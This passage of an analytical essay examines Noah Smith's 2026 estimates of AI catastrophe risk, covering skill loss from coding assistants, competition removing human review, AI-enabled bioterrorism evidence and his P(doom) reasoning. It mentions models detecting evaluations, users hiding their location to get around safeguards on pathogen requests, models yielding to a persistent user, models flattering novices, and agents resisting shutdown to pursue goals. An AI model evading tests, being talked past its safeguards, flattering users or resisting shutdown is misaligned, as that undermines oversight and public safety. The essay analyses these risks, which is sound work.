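Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about once in a hundred such trials. Smith quoted the summary's statement that the AI group scored "17% lower", which means 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

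The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would most need if farm software broke down. Shen and Tamkin suspect that programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more trouble. The typical programmer without AI encountered three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical programmer with AI encountered one.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code, and they averaged 24 percent and were also the slowest. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

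The trial measured how well people learned something new, so it did not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which is what Smith's word "atrophy" suggests. It lasted about an hour, the quiz came straight afterward, and nobody had to repair a broken program at work. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to rely on the assistant instead of thinking the task through. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a blog post from the same week, the software engineer Goedecke noted that people were already treating the trial as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". It proves neither, since the AI group was not slower and the trial tested knowledge of a single library.

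The assistant was also a chatbot, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave people with less to do, which is plausible, but their trial didn't test it. Two early trial runs on another recruitment platform did give some unplanned evidence of how tempting AI is. In those runs, 25 to 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite strict warnings.

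Later research supports the concern but not the idea that everyone will lose the ability to program. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had been on teams for elite contests that ban AI. The study covers years instead of an hour, though it can't establish that AI caused the difference. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people also improved less when AI help replaced their own reasoning.

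One reader compared coding to arithmetic, which schools still teach decades after the calculator and which people could soon relearn if they lost their calculators. Another reader answered that this assumes the future will resemble the past. The comparison is reassuring about the long run, but people could not spend two years learning to program if food were running out. However, a few thousand people who can repair tractor software might be enough for a whole country, and the Codeforces results suggest that the best programmers may keep their skills. The starvation scenario therefore depends less on what happens to the average programmer than on whether anyone pays to keep a small number of experts who know these machines.

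### Calling in another AI

Smith had a simpler reason for not putting starvation at the top of his list. He expected AI to remain divided among many companies, none of which had yet held even a brief monopoly. If the AI that wrote the software for tractors went rogue, people could probably use another AI to fix it. He allowed that this could fail if all the AIs colluded against humans, or if the rogue one locked people out of the machines so that no other AI could reach them.

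Smith was right about competition. Willison (2026) recounts in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the title of best model changed hands five times in November 2025. Access to any one model can end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when the US government put Claude Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release. Users got it back on 1 July, and in the meantime they could use other companies' models.

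Rival AIs might still overlook the same flaw without colluding, because companies train them on much of the same text by similar methods. If no human could understand the broken software, no human could check the repair either, and people would have to trust the second AI as completely as the first. Tests would help, though, because a farmer can see whether the harvester starts. Broken software is also easier to fix than most disasters. A company can restore a program from a copy, but a vaccine developed by a rival AI could not bring back the people a virus had already killed.

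### How competition removes people

Smith extended his conclusion well beyond farming, writing that "brute economic forces" would push people out of the loop wherever that was possible. A person is "in the loop" when they have to check or approve what the AI does before it takes effect. Smith expected such review to become uneconomical in any field with plentiful data, verifiable results and no physical bottlenecks. These are largely the conditions that let AI learn to program. The tests used to train a model can also replace the person who inspected its work.

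For example, suppose a company pays an engineer $50 to review each change an AI makes to its software. One change in a hundred contains a serious error that would cost the company $10,000, and the engineer catches half of these errors. Each review then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50, which equals its cost. If the AI improves until only one change in a thousand has such an error, a review saves an average of $5, and a company that keeps paying $50 for it will have higher costs than rivals that skip the review. If engineers also become worse at finding errors, as the trial suggests they might, reviews will save even less.

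So far the company is behaving sensibly. But suppose each error would also do $1 million of damage to other people, and the company would never have to pay for it. A review would then prevent an average of $505 in total damage, ten times what it costs, and the company would still drop it. Economists call such damage an *externality*. Smith's argument depends on something like an externality, because if companies bore the full cost of their mistakes, they would stop checking only when it was no longer worthwhile for anyone.

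One of Smith's readers thought competition would also hurt companies that handed over too much to AI, since more careful rivals would outperform them. Competition should discourage frequent mistakes, which customers notice, but it is poor at preventing a disaster that happens once in fifty years, because the careless company can undercut the careful one for the first forty-nine. Another reader pointed out that people still buy cars from dealers and go to yoga classes in person, although technology has made neither necessary. People keep human workers whose company they enjoy, and the law sometimes requires them. But hardly anyone buying bread cares whether a person has checked the harvester's code, so in Smith's examples, keeping people involved would probably take a law or full liability for the damage.

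When Smith asked GPT-5.2 about the danger of engineered viruses, all its recommendations included keeping humans involved in the research. He doubted that laboratories around the world, including those in China, would keep humans involved if full automation made them more productive. By his own conditions, biology should be slower to automate than software, because experiments take time and a computer cannot test a virus as easily as it tests a function that finds a median.

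## Engineered viruses: his main fear and the evidence for and against it

In February 2026, AI bioterrorism was Smith's top doomsday worry. In his scenario, someone who wants to destroy humanity gets an AI agent without safeguards and tells it to design deadly viruses and have them made. The agent hacks into automated virology labs, which produce the viruses without any scientist deciding to make them. Smith wrote that a successful attack would quickly end civilization and quite possibly kill everyone. He said he didn't know whether this was possible, but the thought was keeping him up at night.

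The version he published in August, with the angry sixteen-year-old, needs less new technology. The agent finds an unlicensed laboratory that accepts the order, so it doesn't have to break in anywhere, and human technicians can do the lab work.

### Doing the work instead of describing it

In 2023 Smith compared an LLM that helped terrorists to a search engine, which would still leave them to do the work themselves. In the new scenario, the attacker needs only a motive and a few typed sentences. The AI agent designs the virus and arranges its production, so it hardly matters whether the knowledge was already in a library. Vibe coding made this plausible to Smith. People who couldn't program were getting working software by asking for it, and he imagined people who knew no biology getting viruses the same way.

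This would remove what may be the main protection people have had. According to Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a bioweapon.

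The good record of biologists is little evidence of what would happen if everyone had a biologist's abilities. Suppose that one person in ten million (an invented figure) would kill everyone if it were easy. The roughly 400,000 people who earned American biology PhDs over forty years would probably include no such person, while the world's eight billion people would include about 800. We would therefore expect biologists to have a good record whether or not the danger is real.

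Smith cited four developments as signs that his scenario was becoming possible. Biology laboratories were becoming more automated, algorithms were getting better at simulating proteins, "AI scientists" were running "virtual labs", and LLMs had beaten virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Before 2020, working out the shape of a single protein could take years, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million. Laboratory automation is further behind. Transformer reports that AI-powered robots can already run experiments for researchers in some laboratories, but that many bioengineering tasks still involve too many steps to automate fully. In early 2026, few virology laboratories could make a virus without people, so an AI agent that broke into them would usually have needed human help.

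### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from researchers at SecureBio (a pandemic-prevention nonprofit), the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Virologists helped them write questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The answers usually aren't in textbooks, though a colleague might know them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent language model, describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which include images.

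Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must pick all the true ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except an LLM or a colleague. PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues also report that o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists.

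Virologists can score low on this test and still judge most statements correctly, because a question counts as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is *qⁿ*. With five statements, the experts' score of 22.1 percent corresponds to judging about 74 percent of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8 percent corresponds to about 85 percent. So o3 was clearly better than the experts, but scoring twice as high doesn't mean it knew twice as much.

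Jasper Götting, who led the work at SecureBio, was shocked by the result because the test was supposed to probe the practical knowledge people gain over years of lab work. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without the experience that connects them. An LLM can, which is how it can diagnose a failed experiment without ever having worked in a lab, but somebody still has to carry out its advice. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

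Smith reasonably used the scores as a sign of where AI was heading. They show that an attacker could get excellent advice, but not that the advice would be enough or that an AI could design a new virus.

### Whether AI could design such a virus

The best reply to Smith comes from Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses and other biological systems on computers and develops AI for protein design as part of his job. Wilke seems to be answering the August post, since he mentions a disgruntled teenager. In the passages quoted in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, he accepts that somebody may eventually do some harm with an AI-designed agent. He compares this to a teenager with a fertilizer bomb, who might kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people. He is "quite confident" that for at least a few decades people needn't worry about an attack that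 kills millions.

Wilke's main reason is that viruses face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread. Seasonal flu spreads easily and is usually mild, while the bird flu H5N1 causes much more severe disease but has not spread well among people. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the worst features of both. Wilke sees no reason to think an AI could skip the long and expensive experiments this would take, and he calls the belief that it could a religion.

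Wilke also thinks a virus can be so deadly that it kills fewer people overall. Covid killed many millions partly because most cases were mild enough for people to ignore, so they went on infecting others. He considers Covid close to the worst a pandemic virus can do, and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

This last claim is too strong. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it and still spread around the world for centuries. Transformer gives an estimate that it killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone. The trade-off describes what usually happens in nature, where viruses that spread well leave more descendants and killing gives them no advantage. Smith and Naam make this point in their December 2026 post, writing that natural viruses kill by accident, while people could deliberately design one to kill.

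The smallpox example shows that a very bad virus can exist, but it doesn't answer Wilke's argument that we lack the knowledge to make a new one. An LLM learning to program can run its code thousands of times an hour and check each time whether it worked. No existing program can predict whether a new virus would spread through a human population. Experiments on cells and animals give only partial answers, and they take time, money and a laboratory. One of Smith's readers observed that although destroying is usually easier than creating, a working virus is itself a creation in which a thousand things have to go right.

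Scientists have come closest to designing whole viruses in work on *bacteriophages*, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* describes how researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design 16 that worked, modeled on a virus that infects E. coli. Some were at least as good at infecting it as the natural virus. Designing a virus is harder than designing a protein because a virus's genes have to work together and a single mutation can ruin it. A guest on Rob Wiblin's podcast called the result "huge" because AI had gone beyond nature, though only in a very narrow area.

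The blogger eukaryote, who has studied bacteriophages, is much less impressed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) compares the achievement to training a model on many copies of "The Rime of the Ancient Mariner", asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, and getting the same poem with a few words changed. Even so, eukaryote wants the researchers to stop. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that scientists should be "very cautious" about extending the method to viruses of more complex life. The phages are evidence that AI can design a working virus, but only weak evidence that it could produce something both new and much worse than what it learned from.

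In February Smith wrote that he was "not a biology expert" and planned to ask people who were. By August he had been describing the scenario to people for months and said he had yet to hear "an even halfway-convincing argument" that it was far-fetched. Wilke's argument is at least halfway convincing, because it gives good reason to doubt that a teenager could do this with the AI of 2026. It gives much less reason to be confident that a teenager couldn't do it with the AI of 2040, which falls well within Wilke's few decades. Wilke also suggests that fear of superviruses sells newsletter subscriptions. Smith did put most of the August post behind a paywall, but that doesn't affect whether he is right.

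### Novices with AI on paper and in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley, tested whether AI makes beginners better at biology problems that people can solve at a computer. They used eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some participants could use several AI models from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers also had scores on four of the sets from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them.

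However, only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the multiple-choice and written tests, each answering some questions with AI and some without. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. A person who can't tell good advice from bad may spoil a right answer. That problem matters less in Smith's scenario, where the teenager gives an order and leaves everything else to the agent.

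Almost nine in ten participants said that safeguards gave them little trouble when they looked for information with possible dangerous uses.

The results were very different when people had to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for making a known virus from its genetic sequence. They practiced measuring tiny amounts of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA and tried to produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and up to 156 hours, but nobody told them which materials or procedures to use.

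Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the extra filters for dangerous requests switched off. The others could use the internet but not LLMs. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The result is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances or cutting them by three quarters. With AI, 68.8 percent of participants grew cells, against 55.3 percent without it, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers combined the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with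 a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

So AI probably helped a little. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the transcripts suggest they didn't help more because they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, which a beginner couldn't easily notice. Participants in both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think less of it, while those who didn't became more convinced that it would have helped.

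The trial took place a few months after o3 beat the virologists, and it is a strong warning against treating the virology test as a measure of what people can do with AI. However, the five successes without AI are a little alarming. About one beginner in fifteen, mostly undergraduates, completed the central steps in eight weeks with only the internet and a good laboratory. Half of the participants were studying biology or a related subject, and they were making a harmless virus with a known sequence, which is very far from designing a new weapon. But the need for laboratory skill is a weaker barrier than people who have worked in laboratories sometimes suggest.

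The models have also improved a great deal. METR's time horizon for the best of them rose from around two hours when the trial ended to about a working week by November 2026. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) says that AI now outperforms experts on laboratory troubleshooting, and cites a SecureBio evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. An equally careful trial with the models of late 2026 would be far more informative than arguing over the old one.

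Neither study directly tests Smith's August scenario, because the teenager in it pays skilled technicians to do all the laboratory work. The difficulty of learning to handle cells and DNA is therefore less relevant, and whether a laboratory would accept the order is much more important.

### Laboratories and DNA orders

Scientists routinely buy custom-made DNA. In 2017 a team used about $100,000 worth of it to rebuild horsepox, which is harmless to people but related to smallpox. *Screening* means that a company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before making the DNA. It is one of the few points where someone can stop an attack while the virus is still only a design on a computer.

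James Diggans, of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, thinks screening against known viruses can catch a whole new virus more easily than a single protein, because there is much more sequence to compare. "Synthesis screening operates better on more information rather than less," he told Le Page (2025), in *Should we worry AI will create deadly bioweapons?*. Screening should also be easier if AI-designed viruses closely resemble known ones, as eukaryote says the phages do. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 and other models could design DNA that would both pass screening and work as intended, and none could do so reliably.

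As of February 2026, no American law required companies to screen, according to Transformer. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump withdrew the order, and the deadline for a replacement passed without one. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to require screening.

Smith is more worried about laboratories abroad. In his interview for High Signal's *The Verification Crisis*, he accepted that countries could restrict who may receive viruses by mail and require a person to stay involved in laboratory work. He feared that a careless business in another country would ignore such rules to make money. This is plausible for ordinary DNA, which many companies sell. It is less plausible for finished, dangerous viruses, because greed doesn't explain why technicians would knowingly make something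 that could kill them and their families. They would have to misunderstand the order, and a laboratory with staff skilled enough to make such viruses would probably have someone who could recognize them.

### What the AI companies report

In their own assessments, the companies expressed more worry over 2025 and early 2026, but drew less definite conclusions. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic began applying stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 earlier that year, partly because beginners in its own trials had got noticeably better at planning how to acquire a bioweapon. These trials had only about eight to ten people.

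When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it kept the same level of safeguards and did not think the model needed the next level. It also admitted that it was unsure "how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", where *uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from using the AI. Hong and colleagues' trial, published the same month, shows that Anthropic had good reason to be unsure.

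Google and Anthropic both had experts try to get help with biological threats from their models. According to Transformer, the results show that models speed up experts but tend to confuse novices, because the models flatter them, leave out details and show poor judgment about strategy. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more afraid of someone like a disgruntled virologist than of an untrained person. That would be a different danger from the one in Smith's story. There are far fewer such people, but each would need much less help from the AI.

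Safeguards make misuse harder, but some people still attempt it. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. That is very few for a product with so many users, and some of the five may have been researchers avoiding restrictions on access from their countries. Still, the cases show that a company can't assume it knows who is asking.

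In all these assessments, the models' answers may not show what they would do for a real user, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Anthropic has also said it knows little about the people who might carry out an attack, partly because governments keep such information secret.

### Whether vaccines would come in time

In August, Smith listed five reasons people give for not fearing AI bioterrorism: AI will make vaccines, no doomsday virus occurs in nature, designing one is extremely hard, terrorists lack laboratory experience, and nobody has done it yet. He thought all five were mostly bad reasons.

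Smith answers that vaccines would come too late. Even if an AI designed one within hours, work would start only after people began to fall ill, and people would still have to make, ship and inject the doses. Governments took months to distribute the Covid vaccines after scientists knew how to make them. In Smith's story, researchers produce excellent vaccines overnight, but almost everyone is already infected.

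He is right that faster design would not by itself save people. But his scenario also depends on nobody noticing the outbreak until it has reached most of humanity. Early-warning systems that look for unfamiliar pathogens before many people are ill would make that less likely. Once people knew that the disease was killing most of those who caught it, far more would stay at home than during Covid, when many ignored the rules because they expected to recover. Those at home would still need someone to bring them food.

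Critics and supporters of Smith want many of the same defenses. Wilke recommends monitoring for new diseases, research on vaccines and antiviral drugs, and cleaner indoor air. Smith and Naam also mention detection, treatments and sterilizing indoor air. Air filters work even against a virus nobody has identified. They would also be useful against flu and the next natural pandemic, so a government needn't decide whether Smith or Wilke is right before paying for them. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defense before anyone has demonstrated an AI-designed weapon.

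They differ over how much such measures can achieve. Scharfman and Strahle think AI will help attackers more quickly than defenders, because models improve much faster than anyone can install equipment in buildings. Smith and Naam add that nobody can redesign the human body to make it nearly impossible to infect, the way programmers can repair a flaw in software. They conclude that people also have to stop such weapons from being made. Meanwhile, the US government has been weakening its defenses. It cut almost a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025.

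### Smith's reply to the biologists

By December 2026 a number of biologists had publicly rejected fears like Smith's. Smith and Naam answered on 4 December that experts in one field after another had been astonished by how fast AI overtook them. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050, and AI proved it within weeks. Forecasters had made a similar mistake about biology. The typical expert predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting in 2030, and the typical superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, said 2034, but AI had already done it by April 2025.

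This is good evidence that people underestimate how soon AI will pass a test. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the models that passed this one gave beginners little help in the laboratory that summer. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof at once. Smith and Naam accept that biology is different, and joke that otherwise everyone would already be dead. They also point to OpenAI's report in November that its GPT-6 models could design working proteins without specialized biology software. That weakens one earlier reassurance, since in February designing new biological parts still required specialized tools that were hard for beginners to use.

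Smith and Naam's better argument is that defenses take time to build. If a country needs ten years to build good ones, it has to prepare for the AI of ten years from now, so Wilke's experience with current tools is only a starting point.

They also quote Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist who works on engineering evolution. Esvelt asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilization. He argued that the absence of a published method proves little, because anyone cautious who knew of one would keep quiet. This is partly true, and Esvelt knows far more biology than Smith. But outsiders can't check an argument that rests on what experts are not saying, and there would also be no published method if none existed.

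### Outbreak, collapse and extinction

When Smith asked GPT-5.2 about his scenario in February, its assessment was more cautious than his. According to its answer, automation reduces the expertise an attacker needs but doesn't remove the biological obstacles, and new viruses still require laboratory testing. It rated one or a few pathogens worse than those behind a typical pandemic as more realistic than a whole collection of perfect ones. It put the chance that a single compromised laboratory would lead to a catastrophic outbreak at "still low, but not negligible", and rated extinction as less likely than collapse. Its safeguards soon stopped it from answering, which Smith found encouraging. The answer adds little independent evidence, since an LLM draws on what people have already written, but it was right to separate these outcomes.

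In August, Smith similarly gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10 percent chance of bringing down civilization and about a 30 percent chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction". He said these figures were off the top of his head. If the 30 percent includes the 10 percent, then by his estimates a world-changing attack would have about a one-in-three chance of bringing down civilization.

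That seems too high. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the survivors kept their towns, churches and kingdoms. Covid killed many millions and nowhere came close to ending organized society. Modern cities depend on power stations and deliveries in a way medieval villages did not, so a plague as deadly as the Black Death might damage institutions more today. But a person could accept Smith's 30 percent and still reasonably put the chance of collapse at a few percent or less. The 30 percent is also open to dispute, since Wilke would presumably put it far lower and Smith himself noted that in surveys of experts the biological danger doesn't stand out from other AI risks.

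Extinction is even less likely. Even in Smith's own story, *Here's how we're all going to die*, about a tenth of humanity survives, half of them because they are naturally resistant. He expects the survivors to fall back to the Stone Age within months. But there would be about 800 million of them, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century, and they would still have the libraries, tools and farmland of the people who had died.

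## Spring 2026: a ten percent estimate and AI agents as weapons

Smith first gave a numerical estimate of the risk he now feared in his second interview with Shapira, released on 17 March 2026, according to the show's page on Apple Podcasts. This was about a month after his post on viruses and farm machines. They had last debated in December, in a conversation Shapira released on 5 January, so the change that Shapira announced as tenfold had taken about three months.

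### What rose tenfold

Shapira recalled that in December Smith had put the risk of total extinction at 0.1 percent. Smith agreed and said he would maybe have given 1 percent for the collapse of civilization, since humans are hard to kill off entirely. He was "still pretty much" at those figures for a superintelligence with aims of its own. But he had changed his view of very capable agents that do what people tell them, and he put the chance that they would lead to extinction or collapse at about 10 percent.

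| When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Extinction | 0.1% |
| December 2025, as he recalled it in March | Collapse of civilization | perhaps 1% |
| March 2026 | Extinction or collapse from obedient agents | about 10% |
| August 2026 | Collapse from AI-enabled bioterrorism | about 10% |
| August 2026 | "Truly world-changing" destruction from AI-enabled bioterrorism | about 30% |

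Smith's estimate of the risk of collapse rose tenfold. The new figure is a hundred times the 0.1 percent, but that estimate was for extinction, not a disaster with many survivors. Even the tenfold increase depends on a figure that Smith came up with during the March interview and hedged with "maybe" and "or something". He gave no new estimate for extinction alone. When Shapira suggested 5 percent for a disaster from which humanity never recovers, Smith said he didn't understand how civilizations rebuild well enough to offer a useful number.

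Shapira then asked what the figure would have been if Smith had been thinking about it a year earlier. "Probably about ten percent," Smith answered. Shapira said he had thought they were going to announce a big update. Smith explained that if someone had shown him a year earlier what agents would be like, he would have arrived at 10 percent then. His reasoning makes sense if one splits the estimate into two parts:

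P(doom) = P(agents) × P(doom if agents) + P(no agents) × P(doom if no agents)

Suppose the risk without such agents is close to zero. Someone who thinks the agents have a one-in-ten chance of arriving, and would pose a 10 percent risk if they did, should estimate the overall risk at 1 percent. Once the agents exist, the same person should raise that estimate to 10 percent, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous agents are.

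Smith was responding only partly to news. He had left such agents out of his December figure because he was thinking only of superintelligence, so some of the tenfold increase corrects that omission and does not reflect a rise in danger over the winter. By his own later reasoning, the December figure was already too low when he gave it.

Smith also didn't say what period the estimate covers. He may have meant the next 20 years, since he said he now had a clearer idea of what AI would be "over the next twenty years or so". If the annual risk is constant, a 10 percent risk over 20 years is equivalent to about 0.5 percent a year, or 41 percent over a century.

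Other people's figures are no more precise. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article describes "doom" as a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. Hinton's estimate in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Smith's 10 percent looks moderate beside these estimates, but most of it comes from people misusing AI, while Hinton and Amodei also worry a good deal about AI that nobody can control.

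### A genie before a god

Smith described the future of AI as a sequence of chatbot, genie and god. A chatbot only talks. A genie can do almost anything and can work for a long time without supervision, but it takes its aims from whoever commands it. A god has lasting aims of its own. Smith still thought a god would have little reason to kill people. In his view, "a genie is more dangerous than a god" because it carries out its owner's wishes, and some owners are murderous.

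Smith had previously expected agents to develop more of their own goals as they grew more capable. Watching people use Claude Code changed his mind. People would tell it to build a website or set up a shell company, and it would do so, hardly ever wavering. He concluded that AI could become enormously more powerful, and work unsupervised for far longer, while remaining "a dutiful slave". Under his earlier view, agents would have started to disobey while still fairly weak, and people would have used them less. He now thought this protection might not appear until much later.

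Smith said the growth economist Chad Jones had reached a similar view. Jones had once expected the very good and very bad effects of AI to arrive together, and now expected the bad ones first. This fits Smith's view of disasters as the growing pains of a new technology. Another of his examples was the nuclear arms race, in which the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads before agreeing to limits and dismantling most of them. He thinks a nuclear war in the early 1980s might have brought down civilization, and the genie would be AI's equivalent of that period.

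AI agents still made plenty of mistakes in March 2026, and Smith thought they were sloppier than METR's curve suggests. This didn't reassure him. He argued that driving a car down a street takes far more reliability than killing the world, because a driver has to get everything right and an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each of a hundred virus designs had an independent 2 percent chance of working, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one worked, but the designs would probably not be independent. If they all failed because nobody knows how to make a virus both very deadly and very contagious, as Wilke argues, a hundred designs would be little better than one.

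The line between a genie and a god is also less clear than Smith made it sound. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which Smith dismisses as unrealistic, got its goal from people who wanted paperclips, so it is a genie that never stops carrying out its first order. The argument about instrumental convergence depends less on where an AI's goal comes from than on how far the AI will go to achieve it. An agent whose owner tells it to earn as much money as possible over five years has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

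So agents' steady pursuit of human orders, which made Smith worry about murderous users, should also have made him somewhat more worried about the machines themselves. He partly allowed for this, since his second most likely catastrophe is an agent that misreads an instruction. Companies have obvious reasons to want agents that pursue profits for years, so it would not be enough for him to reply that most agents stop when they finish a limited task, such as building a website.

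### Where the ten percent came from

Smith arrived at his estimate partly by arguing with chatbots. He asked the best models from several companies for their own estimates, which began at 1.5 percent. He then "badgered" them, asking whether they had considered one factor after another, until their estimates reached about 10 percent and stopped rising. He reasoned that AI models tend to avoid telling people that AI will kill them, so a figure reached only after repeated questioning deserved some weight. Shapira agreed that the models might be biased toward low numbers.

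The opposite bias is at least as likely. Language models tend to give in to a persistent user, and by his own account Smith was trying to make them "more doomy". The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so going from 1.5 to 10 percent multiplies the odds by about 7.3. To justify that increase, Smith's points would have to be 7.3 times as probable in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. They would also have to be new to the models, which had already been trained on a lot of writing about AI and pandemics. A fairer test would have been to start new conversations, press the models just as hard in the other direction and see what estimate they settled on. If they went down to 0.2 percent, the 10 percent estimate would mostly be a result of which way Smith had pushed.

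His other source was a 2023 study of "AI insider forecasters", whose answers he remembered as peaking around zero and again around 10 percent. This was probably the survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2024, because Smith reproduced a chart from it nine days after the interview. His descriptions of it don't quite agree. In March he wrote that about a third of the 800 researchers on the chart gave 10 percent or more and that relatively few gave less than 5 percent, which doesn't fit well with a peak around zero. In September he reported a median of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and an average of 15 to 20 percent. The average is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

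Even a real peak at 10 percent might not mean much, since people who are unsure tend to choose round numbers. A larger problem is that the survey and Smith's estimate cover different risks. The researchers estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and one version of the question was specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI. This is much closer to the danger Smith considers unlikely. His estimate includes a collapse of civilization that leaves survivors, caused mostly by what people do with AI. The survey is therefore a reason for him to reconsider his low estimate for superintelligence, but gives little support to his high estimate for obedient agents.

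Smith concluded more cautiously from the study that people had "better act as if the ten percenters are right". That is a reasonable rule for preparing, because a person who can't decide between zero and 10 percent still has good reason to buy insurance. But the midpoint of that range is 5 percent, and Smith reported 10 percent as his own probability.

He also told Shapira that he would lower his estimate if someone showed him that a supervirus will always be very hard to make, or that agents are much harder to jailbreak than people say. He would raise it if someone thought of another way for AI to kill people. He thought only a virus or an army of robots could do it, with robots "a distant second". He ruled out nuclear weapons because he thought launching all of them would kill at most about 150 million people and cause no nuclear winter.

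That is a minority view among scientists who have modeled nuclear war. Several groups expect smoke from burning cities to ruin harvests for years, and some estimate that the resulting famine would kill billions of people. If they are right, an AI that tricked a country into launching its missiles would belong on his list, and by his own reasoning his total should be higher.

### Why misbehaving agents reassured him

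Smith said that his P(doom) falls when he reads about an AI agent going off track. Shapira guessed the reason incorrectly, and Smith asked him to seek explanations instead of guessing.

One reason was that a somewhat disobedient AI is a less useful weapon. Smith compared it to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. An agent that sometimes refuses orders might likewise protect the human race by refusing a terrorist's.

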